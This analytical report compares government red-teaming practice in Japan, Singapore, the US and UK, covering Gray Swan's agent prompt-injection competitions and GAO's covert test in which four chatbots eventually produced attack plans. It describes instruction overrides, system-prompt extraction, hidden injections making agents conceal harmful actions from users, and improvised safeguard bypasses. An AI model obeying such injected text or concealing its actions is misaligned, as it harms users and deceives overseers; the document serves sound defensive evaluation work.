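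The guide's example is a model that writes operating-system commands for another program to run. The planner points out that an attacker might get the model to write commands the attacker has chosen. Data scientists and security staff then judge how feasible this is and how it would affect the system, which in the worst case could shut down completely. The system manager and the risk department estimate the cost to the business, from lost sales to shareholder lawsuits. Unlike Microsoft's red team, which starts with the impact and works backwards, this procedure starts with the system's structure.

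In step 7, the planner divides each attack into three parts. The first is whether the harmful input can reach the model, either past a filter or inside a document the model reads. The second is whether the model will then produce the harmful output, and the third is whether that output will get past the remaining checks and do damage. By testing the parts separately, the company can see which safeguard failed. A model that writes a dangerous command is much less of a problem if the next program blocks it.

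In step 8, testers first run a large collection of known attack prompts on the model to learn which kinds work. They then adapt these to the scenarios and attack the whole system. The guide warns that automated tools often report successes that didn't happen, so an expert has to check them. It also recommends deciding in advance what counts as a success and how many times to repeat each attack, but doesn't suggest a number of repetitions.

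The red team's report on the results covers the dates, conditions, routes of attack and scenarios. For each successful attack, it includes the exact input and response, why the team counted it as a success and the risk to the system. It also records whether the operators noticed, which few of the procedures discussed so far cover. The final report adds the business impact and proposed fixes.

### The institute's own chatbot test

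For the 2025 revision, the Japan AI Safety Institute tried the method on a chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal documents. Employees used the chatbot for security work, so the team wanted it to explain hacking when the work required it, but not to help with weapons of mass destruction or produce pornography. The institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド 別添* (2025) is the sample final report.

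The team wrote seven risk scenarios, 21 attack scenarios and 70 detailed attack procedures. It dropped one risk scenario, about mismatched access rights, which left 61 procedures. Testers ran about 10,000 attack prompts against the model alone, then tried 100 procedures on the whole system, including the 61 originals, 12 modified ones and 27 new ones. Seven of the 100 worked or may have worked, revealing three weaknesses.

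The institute scores impact and feasibility from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and adds the two scores:

| Weakness | Impact | Feasibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users could override the chatbot's instructions | High for most consequences | Low | 4 (medium) |
| The chatbot didn't filter out confidential documents | Medium | Medium | 4 (medium) |
| The chatbot might reveal its hidden instructions | Low | Low | 2 (low) |

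If a weakness scores 5 or 6, the company has to fix it in the current system. It can leave a weakness that scores 3 or 4 until it next replaces the system, and a score of 2 requires no action in the current system. The proposed fixes include keeping the chatbot's instructions separate from what users type, and scanning documents for confidentiality markings before the chatbot can use them.

The prepared procedures succeeded about as often (four of 61) as those the testers modified or invented during the exercise (three of 39). But only an invented procedure revealed the third weakness, which a fixed list of attacks would have missed. This modestly supports Microsoft's view that people remain crucial to red teaming.

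The final ratings look too lenient. The annex to the guide, also called *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), reproduces the team's planning sheet, which rated both malicious prompts and wrongly uploaded documents as high risks. The attacks then worked, yet the final report rated both weaknesses medium. The lower rating may be justified for the documents, because the team planted a confidential file itself, which tested what happens after a wrong upload but not how often people make that mistake.

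The low feasibility score for the first weakness is harder to defend. A low score is supposed to mean that an attack needs advanced expertise, a new technique, detailed knowledge of the system or special access. Only employees could use the chatbot, which counts as some protection, but most of the successful prompts were a few ordinary sentences. With a medium feasibility score, the total would be 5 and the company would have to fix the weakness immediately.

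The guide's division of work may encourage lenient ratings. The red team's leader decides the overall risk of each scenario during planning, but the system manager writes the final report and so helps decide how serious their own product's failures were. Feffer and colleagues worried about conflicts of interest in internal red teams, and here the conflict arises after the red team has finished. A company could reduce this conflict by asking the red team to rate the findings too and sharing both ratings internally.

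The example also conflicts with the guide in places. The guide describes fixing flaws as essential even when they do no direct harm, because attackers can use them to carry out further attacks, yet the example requires no immediate action on the hidden instructions. The guide also describes attackers as likely to use sophisticated techniques, but the attacks that succeeded in the example were fairly simple.

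The largest gap, which the final report acknowledges, is that the team didn't check whether the chatbot's answers were true. The team had decided that the chatbot needed strong protection against misinformation, because employees might act on false security advice. A company could complete all 15 steps and still know very little about how often its product is wrong.

### Which companies the guide cites

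Microsoft appears in the Japanese guide only as the maker of PyRIT, one of eight testing tools in an appendix. Other tools come from NVIDIA, Meta, the UK's AI institute and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The references include an Anthropic article on the challenges of red teaming, OpenAI's page about its network of outside red teamers, and NIST's generative AI profile. The annex says Japan's institute studied industry practices as well as published work.

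The guide openly draws on companies, but doesn't cite Microsoft's eight lessons. Its first version came out four months before Microsoft's paper. The 2025 revision could have used the paper, and it agrees with Microsoft about testing whole systems and considering users who come across harmful information by accident. But the institute attributes the revision's new practical detail to its own chatbot test.

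### Singapore's 17 applications

Singapore began with tests of companies' products. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations already using generative AI with firms that specialise in testing it (AI Verify Foundation, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*).

*Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) reports that 16 testing firms and 17 organisations with applications to test took part, in ten industries. The AI Verify Foundation counts more than 100 participants from nine "geographies" and released 17 case studies on 29 May 2025.

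The testers examined the applications rather than the models behind them, and one of the main lessons was that testing an application is very different from testing a model. For example, a model may score very well on general knowledge and still give the wrong answer when an application retrieves an outdated document. The foundation's executive director told Damazo-Santos that the stakes are much higher in real-life uses than in chatbots and personal productivity tools.

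Another lesson was that automation could not replace human experts. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) reports that they were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. The pilot gives partly independent support to Microsoft's fifth lesson, which is similar, because the testers came from many firms and were testing other organisations' products.

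IMDA also worked with Singapore Airlines and the testing firm Resaro on the airline's search assistant. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* presents the method as a reference for testing other assistants that search documents and base their answers on them. Resaro argues that outside testers can find blind spots and build trust. This is plausible, but Resaro has a commercial interest in companies believing it.

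In a public red-teaming challenge in 2026, participants tried to extract data from simulated applications in seven tasks, in English and regional languages. IMDA (2026) reports in its first observations that simple prompts can be enough to make an application leak data. Applications may also protect data inconsistently, because a model's answers vary, and may behave differently in different languages. These findings support Microsoft's advice to try simple attacks first and to test in more than one language. But the applications were simulated, so the findings don't show how often real products leak data.

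### What went into the Starter Kit

Singapore published a draft of the Starter Kit together with the pilot's results. IMDA (2025) called the pilot's insights the "blueprint" for the kit. The public could comment on the draft until 25 June 2025, and more than 60 companies did. IMDA also held workshops with industry before publishing version 1.0 in January 2026.

In addition to the pilot, AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* credits Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and Government Technology Agency, which had already developed and run AI tests for government bodies. The kit therefore draws on both company practice and the government's own experience as a user of AI.

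The foundation's cookbooks, which are ready-made sets of tests, cover four risks. The examples here are of what could go wrong with an airline's chatbot:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The chatbot invents a baggage allowance |
| Undesirable content | It insults a passenger |
| Data disclosure | It reveals another passenger's booking |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | A user talks it into ignoring its instructions |

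The first risk concerns whether the answers are true, which nobody checked in the Japanese example. Tests for the last two overlap with a conventional red-team exercise.

The pilot's focus on applications carried over, since the kit is for testing applications and includes advice on choosing and designing meaningful tests. The lesson about human experts is harder to find in the automated part, which AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes. A company connects its application to the testing software, chooses a cookbook such as data disclosure, decides how many prompts to run and provides access to a second language model that acts as the judge. The software then gives the application a grade from A to E and produces a downloadable report.

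The grade is easy to understand, but it can hide how little testing a company has done. A clean result from ten prompts is much weaker evidence than one from 300. The judge (GPT-4o in the foundation's example) can also make mistakes, so someone should read at least some of the conversations. A customer who sees an A should ask how many prompts it is based on and who checked the judge.

### Two ways of learning from companies

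Japan's institute learned from industry mainly by reading about its practices, then tried the resulting method on one system. Singapore tested 17 applications with the organisations that ran them and used the results to write its kit. Singapore's kit is therefore the clearer example of a government developing its practice jointly with companies, while Japan's guide is the clearer example of a government borrowing from industry and citing what it borrowed.

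Seeing 17 applications in ten industries should have taught Singapore's officials more about the variety of real products than a single chatbot could teach Japan's. But the pilot's participants weren't neutral judges of how much testing a company needs. Testing firms benefit from guidance that encourages companies to test, and growing the market for outside testing was an official aim of the pilot, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). That aim is reasonable if outside testing works.

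Japan's approach produced unusually complete documentation. A reader can follow the chatbot exercise from the list of risks to the final ratings and disagree with any step, which is rarely possible with Microsoft's case studies. The example is also a teaching aid, and the institute says other companies may rate risks in their own way.

The two governments have also learned from each other. Japan's guide lists the AI Verify Foundation's testing tool, Project Moonshot, and cites two Singaporean documents on testing and governing AI. The two countries published a joint testing report through the international network of AI safety institutes. Some similarities between their guides may therefore come from this contact rather than from a common source in industry.

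It is less clear how many companies use either guide. In July 2025, Singapore opened a permanent successor to the pilot, a "sandbox" in which companies can test real applications (Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*). The Japan AI Safety Institute released a free evaluation tool in September 2025, and about ten companies then joined a group to give feedback and discuss its development, according to the Japanese edition of the institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). These are signs of interest, but they don't show that companies follow the guides.

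### Testing without a red team

Japan's sample exercise involves 17 people and takes about four months. A small company can't run an exercise that size, but its existing staff can do some of the most useful steps.

Suppose a travel agency with twelve employees adds a chatbot to its website, built on a commercial model, that can read customers' bookings and issue refunds. The owner and the web developer could do a short version of step 6 in an afternoon by drawing a diagram of the system and listing what the chatbot can read and do. They would probably notice that it doesn't need to issue refunds by itself. Removing that ability takes almost no work and protects the agency even from attacks that nobody has thought of.

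The Japanese guide also allows the developer to check, without attacking the chatbot, which plug-ins and other software it uses and whether those versions have known flaws. Such a check could have caught the outdated video component that Microsoft's red team found.

The worst remaining risk is probably that a stranger could read someone else's booking. The agency can test this with invented customers on a copy of the website. Following the guide's three parts, an employee pretends to be another customer and checks whether the request reaches the model, whether the model finds the booking, and whether the website shows it. Giving the chatbot access only to the logged-in customer's bookings is a much stronger protection than instructing the model not to reveal other customers' bookings, because a persuasive prompt can't reveal data the chatbot has no access to.

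The agency can then run the Starter Kit's automated tests. They cover far more prompts than the employees could type, though the agency may have to pay for the model that grades the chatbot's answers. Employees should read the failures and a sample of the passes. They should also write some tests themselves, because a general set of prompts won't cover the agency's cancellation rules. If many customers write in Malay, a Malay speaker should test the chatbot in Malay.

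Reading the guides won't make these employees experienced attackers. If the chatbot handles passport numbers or medical requirements, the agency should pay an outside tester to attack that part of the system, even if it can't afford to have the whole system tested. The Japanese guide also recommends testing again after changes to the model, the safeguards or the chatbot's instructions. A small company can do this fairly cheaply if it has kept the prompts and results from the first test.

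## US and British government institutes: joint testing with companies

The guides from Japan and Singapore leave testing to companies, but in the United States and Britain, government staff also test the most capable models themselves, often before public release. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. Both rely on companies for access to unreleased models and develop their methods partly with those companies.

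### Testers without legal powers

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025 to emphasise security risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. The institute has belonged to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since July 2026. It does research, tests models under agreements with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and provides Inspect, a free software platform for running safety tests. Its testers reportedly found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop a biological weapon, and the developer fixed them before release.

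The AI Security Institute can advise ministers, but it can't give orders to companies, so it can't delay a release as a regulator could. It wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026), and he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces a passage in which the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that nobody knew how far this would go. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

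*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Part of the difficulty is probably that testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason not to annoy it.

CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the US government's main point of contact with industry for testing commercial AI. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate their models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from across government can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings.

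By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, although it had no legal right to that access. But NIST doesn't list the evaluations or report how long they took, what they found or whether any of them delayed a release, so the total is weak evidence that the testing was thorough. The agreements are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so developers decide what to fix. Besides improving safety, the agreements are meant to help the government understand international competition in AI.

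CAISI has no power to compel companies, but they may still find it hard to refuse its requests because the government it works for has other ways of applying pressure. Giella (2026) reports in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* that in December Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the Trump administration for stepping in informally during 2026 and insisting that companies delay releases or do more testing.

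### What Microsoft and CAISI will build

The May agreement with Microsoft covers methods as well as access. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company and NIST will work together on adversarial assessments, which test for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways a system can fail. They plan to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows so that different testers can assess safety and security more systematically and reproduce one another's results.

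Microsoft says this work also builds on its AI red team's "novel research and tools to detect compromised models at scale". A compromised model is one that someone has tampered with, for example by training it to misbehave only when given a certain phrase. Microsoft's statement is the clearest explicit link between the red team's experience and a government's methods. NIST's generative AI profile and the EU's code resemble Microsoft's practice in places, but neither credits the red team.

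The link is fairly narrow, though. Microsoft describes the red team's contribution as research and software for finding tampered models, which none of the eight lessons is about. Microsoft is also the only source for this contribution, since NIST's announcement doesn't mention the red team. Microsoft's statement describes work that the two sides intended to do. Outsiders can't check how much of a shared dataset or procedure came from Microsoft until the two sides publish it.

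More reproducible testing would help to standardise red teaming, a problem Bullwinkel and colleagues left open, and would partly address the complaints from Carnegie Mellon. But neither Microsoft nor NIST presents the agreement as a response to either paper.

Microsoft made a separate agreement with the British institute. They will study how to evaluate high-risk abilities, whether the safeguards against them work, and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft's red team had already done similar work, testing how chatbots respond to users in distress, but the company doesn't say that the new research continues it.

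Microsoft wants government partners because they have scientific and national security expertise that a company lacks. This reasoning is convincing for weapons, where an assessor may need classified information to judge whether an answer is dangerous. It also fits the red team's reliance on specialists.

Microsoft will help develop methods that CAISI could use to test Microsoft's own models, and it intends to use what it learns when designing and testing its products. That should make the products safer, but a developer that knows a test well can also end up tailoring its models to that test. CAISI could limit this by sharing the method but keeping some test items private, much as Gray Swan does with its benchmarks.

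### 1.8 million attacks

The institutes have worked with a wider group of companies on public competitions run by Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The British institute and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the competition, and nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes.

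Participants attacked agents built on 22 models from eight companies, without knowing which model was which. Some of the models were not yet public. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent a job, simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, an assistant had access to medical records, and a participant succeeded by getting it to disclose another patient's file. Other scenarios involved forbidden purchases, harmful content or instructions that conflicted with the agent's rules.

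Automated judges gave the first verdict on each submission, and participants could appeal to experts from the government institutes. The two institutes coordinated the judging, which matters because several sponsors had models in the competition.

Participants made about 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Every model showed each forbidden behaviour at least once. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

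About 3.3 percent of attempts succeeded, based on 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 percent with the more exact figure of 62,000 successes. Zou and colleagues also divide successes by user sessions instead of attempts, which gives 12.7 percent. A session can contain many attempts, and an average of about four would roughly account for the difference.

Participants who hid instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for those who typed their attack directly to the agent. This agrees with Microsoft's finding that prompt injection through outside content is the most reliable way to attack an agent.

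After the competition, the researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. An attacker with a good collection of existing attacks could expect to succeed quickly. The result doesn't apply to a beginner without such a collection, because every attack tested had already worked on at least one model.

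### An attack the user doesn't notice

Gray Swan ran another competition in late 2025, with 13 newer models, 41 scenarios and a prize pool of $40,000. This time all the attacks were prompt injections hidden in outside material. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant checking a user's inbox marked an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary, so the user would have missed the deadline without knowing anything was wrong.

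Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. This is very close to the 2025 rate, probably by coincidence, since the models, scenarios and definition of success were all different.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants hijacked every model at least once. This result alone is not very informative, because a large enough competition will break almost any model. Even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, faced about 12,000 attempts. If only one in 4,000 attempts succeeded on average, the chance of at least one success in 12,000 would still be about 95 percent.

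The differences between models are more useful, for example to a company choosing a model for an agent that reads strangers' emails. Attacks succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could choose their targets, but most models faced 130 to 160 people each, so uneven attention probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

The absolute rates are harder to apply to real products. Participants could see the conversation before they attacked and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would first have to find this out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. They didn't test attackers who adapt to what the agent does and try to mislead it over a longer conversation.

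These models are also old now, and newer ones may resist attacks better. When the researchers reran 2,679 selected attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

This competition is unusually good evidence of joint development because the paper describes who did what. The British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and CAISI contributed to the method of analysis. Staff of both institutes co-wrote the paper with employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models, while the two institutes received the full data, so they can compare weaknesses across companies better than any single developer can.

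CAISI says it will use the data from this joint exercise with industry to improve its security measurements and to advise on future competitions. Its account doesn't credit Microsoft or mention the company's red team.

Repeating the competition helps keep its results current. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It names one partner as the "US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently a new name for CAISI. Each round is supposed to bring new scenarios and the latest models, so a developer can't do well just by blocking the attacks from the previous round.

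### A hundred attempts

A success rate of 3.3 percent may sound low, but an attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$, the same expression an assessor uses for a clean test. The chance of at least one success is everything else:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

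With $p = 0.033$ and $n = 100$, the chance that every attempt fails is $0.967^{100}$, or about 3 percent. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 97 percent of the time, and has an even chance after only 21 attempts. The table gives the same calculation for the most and least resistant models in the later competition:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
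|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 3.3% (2025 average) | 29% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, a more resistant model mainly delays attackers. As in the email contest, delay does little to stop an attacker who can fail repeatedly without penalty.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula can be badly wrong in either direction. One reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks work 33 percent of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is still 3.3 percent, but an attacker who picks one scenario at random and tries it 100 times has only about a 10 percent chance of success, not the 97 percent that the formula gives.

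Something like this happened with Claude Opus 4.5, which faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, there would probably have been about seven scenarios in which no attempt succeeded. There were 24. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the difference, but the model was probably also much stronger in some scenarios than in others. For a company using the model, the success rate of attacks in its own type of application matters more than the average.

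Attackers also differ in skill. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The average gives a hundred attempts by that person the same weight as a hundred by a beginner, though they are not equivalent.

Attack attempts are least independent of one another after one succeeds. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had first worked, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found one of these attacks therefore has about an even chance on the next attempt, rather than one in 200 or one in 30, and can reuse the attack on other people or sell it. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, so an attack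 found on one product can endanger many others.

Defenders can also make attempts depend on one another by blocking an account or repairing the weakness after the first few failures. The competitions didn't include these responses. An assessor can still use the formula as a rough warning that a low success rate per attempt doesn't make a system safe, but should be reluctant to report the 97 percent as a forecast.

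### Seven pages that nobody can read

In June 2026, President Trump directed his staff to write tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official said on 3 August that the details were final. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The tests are voluntary, and the official didn't explain what they measure or how the government will report the results.

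The companies learned more about the tests than the public did. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the week before to discuss the tests and his company's upcoming models. Developers may well have influenced the framework, but without the text, outsiders can't tell what they asked for or what they got.

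*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished.

By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued to obtain the framework. It filed the suit on 1 September, after requesting the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026) sets out the organisation's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Allen supports rigorous testing of frontier models, but objects that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without legislation or outside oversight. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the complaint's description of a "secret de facto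 regulatory regime".

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to release the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, which ran to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the accompanying list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, mostly emails, AI companies are told which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

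The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal and presidential discussions to justify withholding the framework. It treats the lists of partners as confidential business information. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

It is reasonable to keep the exact hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models on published tests and criminals might learn something useful from them. But the government could announce which companies take part, who runs the tests and what happens after a bad result without revealing any test items. A seven-page document is unlikely to contain the tests, which makes it harder to see why the public can't read any of it.

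Because of the secrecy, outsiders don't know whether the White House framework has a threshold, so they also can't compare it with NIST's framework or the EU's code.

### Who writes the exam

In September, six leading AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards that Trump called "morally binding". On 8 December, Microsoft's president, Smith, went further and said that Congress should give a government agency the legal authority to impose safety standards, the way the Food and Drug Administration vets and approves drugs (AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026)). He wants the law passed in the first half of 2027. The law would let the government halt the release of a frontier model it considered too dangerous, a power CAISI doesn't have.

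Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes three layers of testing. Companies would test their own models, qualified outsiders would assess them independently, and the government would test for the most serious risks. Models at the "true frontier" would have to undergo government tests before release.

Microsoft thinks governments should build on practices already emerging across industry and involve industry experts "from the start", while keeping authority over requirements, oversight and important decisions. This is in effect what Microsoft's red team offered with its eight lessons in 2025, except that the resulting tests would now have the force of law.

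Companies could influence how their own models are tested, even without being dishonest. A company's experts will tend to suggest tests they already know how to run, which cover harms the company has already thought about. If the experts also advise on thresholds, they will know roughly which ones their next model can pass. Rules that suit the largest developers may also be hard for a new competitor to meet.

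Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download, from its proposal to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. That would protect some of the competitors the rules might otherwise hurt. But a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, which is a good argument for testing a dangerous one before its release, whoever made it. Somebody will also have to define the "true frontier", and every company near the line will have an interest in where it falls.

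The case for involving companies is mostly practical. They know their products best, and Smith himself urged the government to hire more people with AI safety expertise, which suggests that it doesn't yet have enough. Industry involvement also needn't produce flattering results. Companies helped to design the later Gray Swan competition, which still ended with a published ranking in which their own models failed. But in that competition, outsiders attacked the models for prizes and the institutes received all the data, while the White House framework gives the public no comparable assurance.

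Smith's comparison with drugs is useful here. Drug companies usually run the clinical trials of their own products, but the regulator decides what evidence it needs and whether the drug can go on sale. AI companies could likewise supply much of the method for testing AI without deciding what counts as a pass. Microsoft accepts this division in principle, but keeping to it is harder because most of the people who understand the tests work for the companies.

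Other developers want different rules. Giella reports that OpenAI is more cautious than Anthropic about letting the government block a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further than Smith and wants a compulsory waiting period before some uses of AI, as well as evaluators working inside companies. These proposals all come from companies that the law would regulate. Congress could take their technical advice and still have an agency write some of the tests without showing them to the developers beforehand.

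## The US Government Accountability Office's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. Its investigators posed as ordinary customers and tried to get the chatbots to help plan an attack, and all four eventually did. GAO published its report on the test, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 18 November.

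Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security or the economy. The work was unusual for GAO, which normally reviews what the government does, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). In 2024, GAO had described how developers test their own models and where that testing falls short, but this time its own investigators tested the models.

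### Posing as beginners

GAO chose two scenarios after talking to experts. In one, an attacker wants to kill many people with a homemade explosive device. In the other, an attacker wants to cause economic damage by attacking the electrical grid. GAO then picked the four most popular chatbots as of April 2026, based on usage statistics, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It labelled the results A to D and did not publish which letter belongs to which company.

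*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators opened free accounts as invented people who knew little about AI, and later paid for three of the four services to get higher usage limits. A test ended when the chatbot produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours if it had not.

The investigators began with prepared prompts from NIST, the non-profit MITRE and academic studies. These failed on all four chatbots, so testing with them alone would have found no problems. The investigators then improvised, writing each new prompt in response to the last answer, and succeeded with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

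GAO's test supports two of Microsoft's lessons, that simple attacks often work and that red teaming needs people. GAO also started from the damage an attacker could do, as Microsoft's red team does. But GAO took its prepared prompts from public bodies and researchers, and its report cites NIST's risk framework and generative AI profile, so the similarity is not evidence that GAO borrowed from Microsoft.

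### Refusals, then a plan

All four chatbots responded to the investigators' prompts with safeguards such as refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. Each still produced enough information for an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Some of the companies' measures came too late. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after the test ended and that two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors.

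One company told GAO that about a third of the 300 or more prompts it received had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to answers that steered the user towards something less harmful. The company was probably OpenAI, which wrote to GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. GAO still obtained a plan, even though more than 99 percent of the responses were acceptable by OpenAI's count.

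The three bad responses may have contained the dangerous parts of the plan, in which case even a very low failure rate was too high. Or the plan may have come mostly from answers that were each acceptable on their own. Scoring whole conversations, as Scale AI does, is meant to catch the second problem.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology and cybersecurity audits, said the safeguards "didn't work". The written report describes them as triggered and then bypassed. Both descriptions are accurate, but Walsh's is more useful for a risk assessment because a refusal reduces risk only if the user doesn't get the same help later in the conversation.

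### Would the plans have worked?

GAO went further than most red teams in checking the chatbots' answers. Experts helped it decide which parts of the plans it could verify safely. The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, checked whether someone could obtain the suggested materials, and visited some of the suggested locations. According to FedScoop, the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

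The investigators built nothing, and for safety and time reasons they couldn't verify every step. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that they also found mistakes, with one chatbot putting roads in the wrong place and another plan overlooking walls that would have blocked the attacker's view.

GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out" plans made with the information. A viable plan could still fail, because success also depends on things like the weather and the police. A finding of viability is still much better evidence of severity than a red team usually has when it stops at the first harmful answer.

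### What one test per chatbot can prove

GAO's result shows that it was possible in spring 2026 to defeat the safeguards on each of these four products with common techniques and a day or two of work.

The test doesn't show that a real beginner could have done the same. The investigators posed as customers who knew little about AI, but they started from published research on misuse and had a reason to keep going after every refusal, when a real beginner might have given up. However, a determined beginner could look up common techniques.

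The test also can't give a useful failure rate. The earlier calculation for clean runs works in reverse too. If all of $n$ independent tests produce a plan, the 95 percent lower bound on the success rate is:

$$p_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For a single chatbot, $n$ is 1 and the bound is 5 percent, so one success is compatible with almost any success rate. Treating the four tests as repetitions of one experiment raises the bound to 47 percent, but assumes that all four chatbots and both scenarios were equally hard. GAO says the sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), an automated comparison of the news coverage.

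The results also can't be used to rank the companies. GAO did not name them, and no chatbot faced both scenarios, so a difference between two chatbots might only mean that one scenario was harder. Random assignment kept the investigators from choosing which company got which scenario, but with only one test per chatbot, it couldn't rule out a difference in difficulty. In its response, Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models.

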